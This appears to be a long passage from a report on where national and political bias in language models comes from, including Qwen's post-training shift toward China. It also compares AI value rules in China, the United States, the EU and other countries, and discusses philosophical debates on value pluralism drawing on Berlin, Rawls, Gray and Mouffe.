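| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China | 21 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China | 1.5 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against China | 3.9 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 2.1 to 1 against China | 0.8 |

Post-training multiplied Qwen's odds by e^3.06, or about 21, taking them from slightly below even to 18 to 1. The paper's abstract reports the final odds as an eighteenfold shift.

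Of the four models, only Qwen clearly preferred China after post-training. The preferences of all three Western models shifted away from China. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland, so its preference doesn't depend on knowledge of what real countries have done.

Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven companies shifted their models in the direction associated with the maker's country or region. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 12.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.125), so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of the shifts is statistically significant (p = 0.032), but Qwen's large shift strongly influences the result. For a Western company, a shift away from China counts as a shift in the maker's direction, which is a loose definition.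 When asked in English, Mistral's chat model also disfavoured France, and it favoured France only when asked in French.

A model's measured preference depends heavily on the answer format. When Bladon and Bent let the chat models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China barely more often than the other country. GLM 4 went from roughly neutral to −2.47, or about 12 to 1 against China. A user who asks an open question may therefore see a much weaker or different preference than the main result suggests.

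The test may also miss a view of China that a base model has absorbed, because base models are built to continue text, not to choose between A and B. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score is weak evidence of its leanings. The other base models put nearly all their probability on A or B, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might reveal an existing bias instead of creating one.

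### Do the two papers conflict?

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Waight and colleagues mostly compare languages within one finished model, using open questions about the Chinese state. Bladon and Bent compare two stages of training, mostly in English, using invented disputes that don't involve Taiwan, Xinjiang or Hong Kong. Pretraining text could explain why one model's answers praise the Chinese government more in Chinese, while post-training explains why the answers of Alibaba's model favor China's side in English.

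Some evidence in each paper supports the other's view. The slant that Llama 2 acquired from scripted articles survived its post-training, so an ordinary round of instruction examples doesn't erase a slant acquired in pretraining. But the slant shrank when the researchers translated those examples into Chinese, so post-training in the right language can evidently weaken it. Companies also use far more post-training data than the 6,706 examples used here.

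In Bladon and Bent's data, the language effect seems to begin before post-training. All seven base models were more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the direction of each shift were random, all seven would go the same way only once in 64 times. Chat models didn't show a significantly larger language effect than base models. The shifts are small and the models probably share some training text, but the shifts are what one would expect if Chinese text presents China differently from text in other languages.

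Neither paper can explain the differences between finished models from different companies, such as those Buyl and colleagues found. Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and judged DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Chinese web text alone doesn't seem enough to explain such a large gap in both languages, and Chinese content rules give DeepSeek a reason to shape its answers. But the two companies also chose different pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which stage of training produced the gap.

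Research on domestic politics gives more support to pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the English text used to train three open models. Every dataset had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. They also scored the text and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and most base models already showed this link.

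However, the post-training data also leaned left, so this correlation can't show which stage would have more influence if the two leaned in opposite directions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between a model's political leanings and its post-training data, but the search found relevant documents for fewer than half of the 32 court cases it covered.

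### Example answers, raters and written instructions

"The humans" in Bladon and Bent's title could refer to several groups, because post-training has several parts. These include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation, which later trains it on raters' choices. Companies disclose too little for Bladon and Bent to say which part changed Qwen.

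Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both steps and found that the example answers mattered most. They used two popular datasets, both created to teach models to follow instructions rather than to give them opinions on topics such as immigration. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, 72 per cent of the relevant answers took no side. In Alpaca, which a model wrote, 67 per cent supported the position in question. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca became more likely to support immigration.

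Raters had less influence in these experiments because the answers they preferred usually differed from the rejected ones in length or tone, and seldom in position. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting change minimal, but that understates some of their figures. On climate change, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27. The researchers then built pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive one as preferred. Training on these pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53 with one common method, but had almost no effect with another that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

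*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) fits this explanation. It tracks OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The chat version showed no preference for harmless options after supervised fine-tuning but developed one during preference optimisation. A version built for reasoning never developed one. The raters' pairs for the chat version differed in how they treated the user, while those for the reasoning version differed in the quality of the reasoning. Similarly, raters' views on Taiwan would have little effect on a model unless some of the pairs contained different positions on Taiwan.

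Raters' choices also reach the model indirectly, because developers often train a reward model to predict which answers raters would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model is built from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. One developer had used the same ratings to build a reward model from each. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom". The base models show the same difference. Part of an apparent effect of post-training can therefore come from pretraining, through the reward model.

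Written instructions can also determine what post-training teaches. Bhatia and colleagues produced the opposing answers in their experiment by prompting a model to argue for or against each position, so a short prompt determined the content of thousands of training examples. A company's written guidelines can have the same kind of influence when a model uses them to write or rank answers.

Instructions have less effect if they are given only after training. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved", its preference for China on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of about 4 to 1. None of these experiments changed a company's guidelines while keeping its raters and example answers the same, so the separate effect of the guidelines is unknown.

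### An experiment that could separate the causes

To measure how much each training stage contributes, researchers need to vary one while holding the other fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The researchers took two base models and two sets of instruction data and trained all four combinations, three times each to allow for chance. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This result may not hold for views about countries, which developers have more reason to shape on purpose.

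For national bias, the two base models should have the same design and the same pretraining text, except that one set leaves out state-coordinated media. Each would then go through two kinds of post-training, for example a Chinese company's and an American company's. If S(P, T) is the score of a model with pretraining P and post-training T, the average effects are:

Effect of pretraining = ½ [S(P₂, T₁) + S(P₂, T₂) − S(P₁, T₁) − S(P₁, T₂)]

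Effect of post-training = ½ [S(P₁, T₂) + S(P₂, T₂) − S(P₁, T₁) − S(P₂, T₁)]

The researchers would also have to check whether post-training changes one base model more than the other. If it does, the stages interact, and the researchers can't assign a fixed share of the bias to each. They should test the models after every stage, in Chinese and in English, using both invented disputes and open questions about governments.

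Pretraining two large models is expensive, and companies rarely release their post-training data. OLMo's published stages would avoid both problems, but its training text is mostly English, so researchers could learn little from it about the influence of Chinese media. A cheaper version could start from the Llama models that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted articles and on ordinary web pages. Researchers could give both models one set of example answers favourable to the Chinese government and one critical of it, and see how much of the original difference between them remains.

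## How governments write values into AI rules

A model's leanings can come from its pretraining text or from post-training, and a government can regulate both. China regulates both and also tests the models' answers. The United States sets conditions for the models that federal agencies buy, while the European Union relies mostly on rights that its law protected long before chatbots existed. The rules differ in the values they name, what they require about truth, and the consequences for companies that break them.

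### China's values test

In 2012 the Chinese Communist Party adopted a list of twelve "core socialist values", including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and honesty. Seven government agencies brought the list into AI regulation in July 2023 with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone offering such a service to the public in mainland China to uphold these values. It also bans content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or is both false and harmful.

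The measures are less strict about truth than about values. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy, but it still requires upholding core socialist values without qualification. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, the final version was milder overall and dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Regulators can still impose penalties under older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

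The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, turns these duties into tests. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft it, so several companies whose models researchers have tested for bias also helped write the official tests. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the standard is only "recommended" and therefore not legally binding. But a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The standard is meant to support that process, so a company that ignored it would have to convince officials in some other way.

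The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight come under the heading of content that violates core socialist values, and they range from inciting people to subvert the state to spreading "false and harmful information". One kind of falsehood therefore counts as a breach of values. Developers check for the risks at several stages:

- Before collecting text from a website or another source, the developer examines a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal and unhealthy", which includes harm to the national image, the source is off limits. Developers who use foreign text must combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion, and "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
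- In post-training, a reviewer must approve every example that teaches the model to avoid the risks. For examples that teach ordinary skills, a manual check of a sample from each batch is enough.
- The finished model answers at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- In a separate refusal test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of one set of questions and no more than 5 per cent of another. The second set includes questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

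Accuracy has no pass mark of its own. Assessors only check that the developer has technical measures to improve it. Some factual errors count in the 90 per cent test, but the question bank needs only 50 questions on false and harmful information and 20 on gross inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. Those 70 would make up 3.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail all of them and still pass. The refusal test also covers requests for false information, but a model that refuses them may still make mistakes in ordinary answers.

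The standard also defines accuracy in an unusual way. Answers should fit the user's intent and conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is a sensible guide to the truth for most questions, but in 1930 most geologists rejected continental drift, so a model that defended it then would have been inaccurate by this definition.

The rules on values and on accuracy can also conflict. For example, a user might ask how many people died in the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward. Scholars' estimates run from about 15 million to 55 million. The rules list history among the subjects a model should not refuse to discuss, and a truthful answer would give the range. Yet an assessor could treat that answer as harmful to the national image, and the list of risks makes no exception for true statements.

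### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (White House, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public.

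The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Its examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Few people would defend those images as history, but the order also counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and this can bring its two principles into conflict. Whether employers treat applicants differently because of race is a factual question. In a field experiment published in 2004, résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. A truthful answer would report such findings, and it would be hard to explain them without mentioning a concept that the order treats as ideology.

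The neutrality principle has a large exception. Developers may include judgements that the user's prompt calls for or that are "readily accessible" to the user, and a vendor can comply by disclosing the system prompt or other documents. A model whose disclosed system prompt is progressive or conservative could therefore qualify as neutral. Under the Chinese standard, disclosure does not excuse a breach of core socialist values.

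Koenig and Rone describe "values signaling", in which governments and businesses try to use the political ideas in AI systems. The order's title fits that description well. Most of the ideological language has gradually disappeared from the purchasing rules that followed.

The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out DEI. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may also request system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and details of any changes the vendor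 made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government, such as California's or China's. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on the two principles to its purchasing staff.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, had more difficulty. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the first two drafts of its contract clause. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that their models followed the principles, and gave DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma. The June draft removed the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, not just make efforts to. It also reserved GSA's right to run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks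 in advance. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the June draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly abandons the neutrality principle. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test a model, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay up to 25 per cent of the affected order's value towards removing the system.

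This wording may not last, because GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The executive order still requires neutrality, so for now a vendor's duties may depend on which agency wrote the contract.

### When obeying one law might break another

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, went further than the purchasing rules by proposing a policy statement that would apply to AI products sold to the public. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws would risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC reasons that consumers expect the most accurate answers available because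 companies market AI as helpful, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal misleads them.

The proposal mentions a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that could lead to decisions against certain people. Colorado had already repealed the law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), but the conflict could arise under any similar one. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment slightly better when it uses postcodes, which also reveal a lot about applicants' ethnicity. An anti-discrimination law might require the developer to leave postcodes out. By the FTC's reasoning, a developer who did this without telling customers might be suppressing accuracy. Telling them would reduce the risk, since the proposal concerns undisclosed changes, according to *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center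 of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Critics attack the FTC's proposal on constitutional grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. Fentonmiller (2026), in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, adds that the FTC has not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it ignores a Supreme Court ruling that gave video games full free-speech protection.

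The theory also wrongly assumes that chatbots have some natural, accurate answer that steering departs from, when post-training steers them all. The FTC would need to explain which kinds of steering consumers already expect. For instance, people who ask a chatbot for medical advice probably expect it to be cautious as well as accurate.

### Fundamental rights in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, aims to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection (Article 1). The Act doesn't single out an ideology to promote or exclude, but it turns some of these values into prohibitions. For example, it bans certain kinds of social scoring, and systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

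The EU AI Act does not require chatbots to tell the truth in general. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", but only from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Accuracy here means how well a system performs its task, and the provider must declare the level in the instructions for use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

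The lender with the postcodes would face both duties under this law. Article 15 calls for "appropriate" accuracy, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act allows a compromise, because appropriate accuracy need not be the highest possible.

Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate obligations. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", its maker must assess and reduce that risk. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, lists the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as an example. False statements therefore matter to EU regulators mainly when they could harm society on a large scale. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

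### National and religious values in India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia

India has applied general internet rules to AI. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A government minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the information technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models. Two weeks later it withdrew that demand but still expected platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

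The ministry's advice refers to 2021 rules that bar content threatening the unity, integrity or sovereignty of India and, separately, information the sender knows to be false. The ban on threats to national unity has no exception for true statements, so it could conflict with accuracy, as the Chinese ban on harming the national image could. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

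Indonesia's 2020 national AI strategy calls for AI ethics that conform to Pancasila, the state's five founding principles, the first of which is belief in one God. A 2023 circular on AI ethics from the communications ministry adds that information from AI that reaches the public should be trustworthy. The circular is guidance and has no penalties of its own.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published its AI Ethics Principles in 2023, also as guidance. Its "humanity" principle bases ethical AI on both human rights and cultural values but does not specify which prevails if they conflict. A principle on reliability requires systems to behave as their designers intended. A chatbot designed to repeat an official falsehood could meet this requirement.

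Every AI developer has to draw limits somewhere, but government rules about those limits differ in how far they reach. The Chinese measures apply to every service offered to the public, whereas an American who dislikes the model that a federal agency has bought can use another one at home. Some people overlook this difference and see all such rules as versions of the same thing. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, told the magazine editor Gardels that cultures with different values will censor different things. For example, China might censor criticism of the Party, while the West restricts speech about race and gender, and Islamic countries restrict blasphemy.

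### One word, different duties

| Jurisdiction | Values named | Duty about truth | Main consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Core socialist values | Improve accuracy, including fit with "mainstream perception" | Failed assessment, or penalties under other laws |
| United States (federal purchases) | Ideological neutrality | Truthful answers; in GSA contracts, "reasonable efforts" | Suspension or loss of the contract |
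| European Union | Fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law | Appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems | Fines |
| India | National unity and integrity | No information known to be false | Loss of liability protection |
| Indonesia | Pancasila | Trustworthy information | None specific to the guidance |
| Saudi Arabia | Human rights and cultural values | Behaviour as designed | None specific to the guidance |

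A company that sells one model in several of these places can't treat "accuracy" as a single requirement. For example, if a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnoses falls into the high-risk category, European regulators would want to know how often it is right. A Chinese assessor would look for answers grossly at odds with science or mainstream perception. An American agency would also expect the chatbot to acknowledge uncertainty where studies conflict. The best version of the chatbot could satisfy all three, but they might not all accept the same answer to a question about the Great Leap Forward.

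"Bias" causes more trouble because its definitions can conflict. In the EU's rules for high-risk systems, it mainly refers to flaws in data that may lead to discrimination against a group. In the American executive order, it refers to ideological slant, which includes some of the methods companies use to prevent discrimination. If a developer adjusts an image generator so that pictures of doctors include more women, a European reviewer may see less bias, while an American reviewer may see more. The result could depend on the request, because an adjustment that seems reasonable for "a doctor" produces a falsehood for "the Founding Fathers", who were real people.

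These differences also affect whether facts can stay shared. If rules only require a model to be accurate at its task, developers in different countries could still agree on what is true. But a company must leave out facts to obey a rule that makes true statements unlawful when they harm the nation's image.

### International agreements

Governments have agreed on much more at the international level. In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China and Russia, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

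The other main agreement is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

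Both texts place human dignity and human rights first, and both call for equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and some human oversight. UNESCO's recommendation also names cultural diversity and the environment. Neither text requires AI systems to give true answers. UNESCO urges governments to teach people how to recognise disinformation, while the convention obliges states to promote trust in AI outputs and protect people's ability to form opinions freely.

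The UNESCO recommendation and the Council of Europe convention differ in legal force. The recommendation isn't binding, though member states are expected to report on what they have done. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It contains no fines, and governments can either apply it directly to private companies or address the risks from companies by other means.

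### From shared principles to practice

Broad agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what they require. In 2019 the researchers Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy each appeared in more than half of the documents. But interpretations of these principles differed, as did the reasons given for their importance and the proposals for carrying them out. They also found few guidelines from Africa or South America, so the agreement was not global.

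UNESCO's recommendation shows how large the gap between stated values and practice can be. It states that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this text and still runs one of the world's largest systems of camera surveillance. Because the recommendation has no enforcement mechanism, the Chinese government risked very little by accepting it.

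Governments with different principles can also adopt similar practices. The Chinese standard and the EU's AI Act both provide for labels on AI-generated images, although the Chinese standard is based on core socialist values and the AI Act on fundamental rights. Such agreement is probably easier to reach on labels than on chatbot answers, because a government can require a label without deciding whether the image's message is acceptable.

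Osoba (2020), in *Technocultural Pluralism*, doubts that the world's AI rules will converge any time soon. He argues that local culture strongly influences technology and that cultures remain diverse, so AI and its regulation will probably stay diverse too. He admits that he is extrapolating from history and doesn't rule out convergence in the long run. He expects continuing friction between regulators, because companies and data move between places with different rules. Rules can also differ within a country, and he gives California and Texas as examples.

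Under American purchasing rules, an agency can make a vendor reveal what it changed in its model to satisfy another government, including a US state. A company that adapts its model to Chinese rules may therefore have to explain those changes to an American agency. It could keep separate versions for the two markets, but each new version could start to differ from the others on facts.

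## Value pluralism, relativism and the case for letting AI values differ

The law may require a company to keep different versions of its chatbot for China and the United States, but that does not settle whether the versions ought to differ. Political philosophers worked out most of the possible answers to that question before chatbots existed. Many of those answers start from value pluralism, the view that there are several real and sometimes conflicting values with no single correct ranking. Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint, but relativism would excuse far more than pluralism does.

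### Berlin's pluralism

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave value pluralism its best-known statement. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he imagines two people, one who believes in always telling the truth and one who thinks the truth can be too painful and destructive. They may discuss it at length and never reconcile their aims. The same kind of conflict can arise within one person, and Berlin saw no reason to conclude that one of the values must be false. Chatbot developers face this conflict when they decide, for instance, how a chatbot should answer a frightened patient who asks about the chances of survival.

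*The Specification Trap* (2025) turns this into an argument against fixing an AI system's values in advance. Even if a developer identified every policy that can't do better on one value without doing worse on another, the system would still have to pick one. It can apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person each time, which becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. The same problem arises when the system applies written principles to a case. This is a good argument against a single formula for every situation, but it proves less about particular choices, since people face the same three options and still make some trade-offs better than others. Berlin thought societies could reach reasonable compromises, though never final ones.

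Philosophers call such values incommensurable, but they disagree about how much the word implies. John Gray, a British political philosopher who wrote a book on Isaiah Berlin, borrows Joseph Raz's definition, which says that incommensurable values "cannot be the subject of comparison". A reviewer in the New York Review of Books objects that this definition depends on a nonstandard idea of comparison. Someone who turns down a job abroad to care for a parent has, in an ordinary sense, compared the two options without a common unit for measuring them.

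In his last essay (1998), Berlin wrote "I am not a relativist". He rejected as false the relativist view that moral differences are like tastes in coffee, which he illustrated with "I am in favor of kindness and you prefer concentration camps". In the same passage, he says that human values are finite in number, though he doesn't settle on a number, and that a person who doesn't pursue one of them can still understand why someone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds many ambiguities in his account, and he never says exactly where the range of human values ends.

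Pew found that nearly all Swedes support same-sex marriage and hardly any Nigerians do. On a simple version of relativism, "the state should allow it" is true in Sweden and false in Nigeria, leaving nothing to discuss. A pluralist can say that equality and loyalty to a religious tradition are both real goods, that any marriage law sacrifices some of one or the other, and that some laws still balance them badly. The poll figures show only that people disagree, which they might do even if one side were wrong.

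Pluralism also differs from neutrality, which is a rule of conduct like the one the American purchasing order imposes on vendors. A pluralist might instead prefer a society with many chatbots, each openly committed to different values.

AI researchers sometimes blur pluralism and relativism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then adds that values are "culturally relative", which is a separate claim. Johnson and colleagues distinguish the two, placing pluralism between relativism and the absolutist view that all values derive from a single one. They also warn that strict relativism could fuel harmful "value-standpoints" such as hate speech and climate denial. But climate denial is a mistake about facts rather than a value, whether or not morality is relative.

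### What pluralism leaves open

In an essay excerpted as *Isaiah Berlin on the difference between pluralism and relativism*, Berlin wrote that "to understand is not to accept." His examples are two eighteenth-century thinkers who tried to see other societies from the inside. Giambattista Vico did this for Homeric Greece but still condemned its brutality. J. G. Herder celebrated the variety of cultures and denounced Alexander, Caesar and Charlemagne for destroying them. A consistent relativist could not condemn anyone in such absolute terms.

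A pluralist can therefore understand why a devout legislator values religious order and still condemn a prison sentence for a same-sex couple. But pluralism alone doesn't justify the condemnation, because if no general ranking of values is correct, no general rule can say that liberty ranks above tradition. Berlin thought the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, which is a further moral commitment.

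For the same reason, pluralism can't show that every country should decide for itself. Getting from "there are many values" to "every government may build its own into AI" requires assuming that a government represents its people and that self-government outweighs the interests of those it might harm. The case for letting AI values differ needs a theory of what people owe one another when they disagree.

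### Rawls on power among people who disagree

The American philosopher John Rawls offered such a theory in *Political Liberalism* (1993). It doesn't require value pluralism to be true. His argument has four steps:

1. Thoughtful people who reason freely will go on disagreeing about religion and morality.
2. Political power is the power of citizens over one another, with force behind it. Those who use it owe everyone under it a justification that each could reasonably accept.
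3. No single religious or moral doctrine can supply that justification, because reasonable people reject each of them.
4. The basic rules should therefore rest on an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different doctrines can each endorse for their own reasons.

Rawls supports the first step with what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why careful people reach different conclusions. Evidence is often complex, and people who agree on what is relevant may weigh it differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they judge. There are usually real considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Two people could accept every number in the Dutch study of young adults from same-sex families and still disagree about marriage for several of these reasons.

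Rawls calls people "reasonable" only if they accept the burdens of judgment and are willing to live by fair terms that others accept too, so a movement that wants to jail its opponents gets no veto. Critics reply that the burdens of judgment affect ideas of justice as much as religion, so if people can reasonably disagree about equality, Rawls's own principles fail his test. The philosopher Jonathan Quong answers that citizens who argue about justice share some premises, such as that citizens are free and equal, whereas people who argue about religion may share none. His answer is fair within a liberal democracy, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects those premises.

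In a brief discussion of same-sex marriage in 1997, Rawls thought that a state could not ban it on religious grounds alone, and that such marriages were admissible, other things being equal, if they were consistent with orderly family life and the education of children. On this view, part of the value question depends on evidence, including the kind the Dutch registers provide. A democratic government's chatbot for its citizens could set out the case for equality, the research on children and what religions teach, but it could not treat a religious doctrine as sufficient reason for a law.

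Rawls set less demanding standards for relations between countries. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) argues that liberal societies should tolerate "decent" non-liberal ones, which consult their members, leave room for dissent and respect a short list of human rights. Same-sex marriage isn't on the list, so a local chatbot could defend a decent society's traditional marriage law. The list includes some liberty of conscience and freedom from slavery, but it doesn't clearly settle whether a decent society may punish same-sex relationships.

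### Is AI the kind of power Rawls had in mind?

Rawls was concerned with power that people can't easily escape. A chatbot can't fine or imprison anyone, and a user who dislikes it can stop using it. He also exempted what he called the background culture, such as churches, universities and clubs, from the demand to argue in terms all citizens could accept. By that standard, a private company's chatbot is more like a newspaper than a court.

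Some AI systems are much more like the court. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, mentions algorithms that recommend whether American prisoners should get parole. A prisoner can't switch to a competing algorithm. In a later essay on AI and justice, Gabriel argues that systems with a role in society's main institutions must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

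For systems outside those institutions, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests considering how they affect other people. If a system affects hardly anyone except its user, people who disagree about how it should work only lose the benefits of cooperating. Disagreement becomes more dangerous when the system substantially harms others. Advice about one person's career seldom causes such harm, but a chatbot that encouraged thousands of users to shun a minority could.

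Rawls's argument applies most directly when a government requires every public chatbot to uphold the state's values, as China's does. The state is then exercising the power and must justify it, even though a company trains the model. A company in a competitive market has less to justify, because its users can leave. Leaving may not protect them much, though, if most of the available chatbots share an outlook. In the questionnaire studies, models from several companies, including a Chinese one, gave answers close to American averages.

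### Peace without agreement

Gray thinks Rawls was too optimistic about agreement on justice, because liberty, equality and security also conflict, and principles of justice that rank them are as open to dispute as a religion. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he proposes a modus vivendi, an arrangement that lets people with different ways of life coexist peacefully without agreeing on what justice requires. Under such an arrangement, Swedish chatbots could favour same-sex marriage and Nigerian ones could oppose it, as long as neither stirred up violence.

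Rawls had already objected that such a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Same-sex couples in a hostile country have a more immediate problem, since they are too few to threaten the peace and have little to bargain with. Gray answers that a legitimate regime must meet minimum standards, including protecting minorities from disadvantage. That would help the couples, but it is a moral demand that some parties to the truce reject, and it brings Gray closer to Rawls than his criticism suggests.

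The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe distrusts consensus. In her view, every consensus excludes someone, and calling the people inside it "reasonable" hides the exclusion. She calls for "agonistic pluralism," in which democracy turns enemies into adversaries who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Under this approach, a chatbot could argue openly for or against same-sex marriage, provided that it treated the other side's position as legitimate. A bland answer that made the two sides seem close to agreement would be worse. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly warns that models may write polished reconciliations of views that remain in conflict, a danger it calls "alignment-induced consensus."

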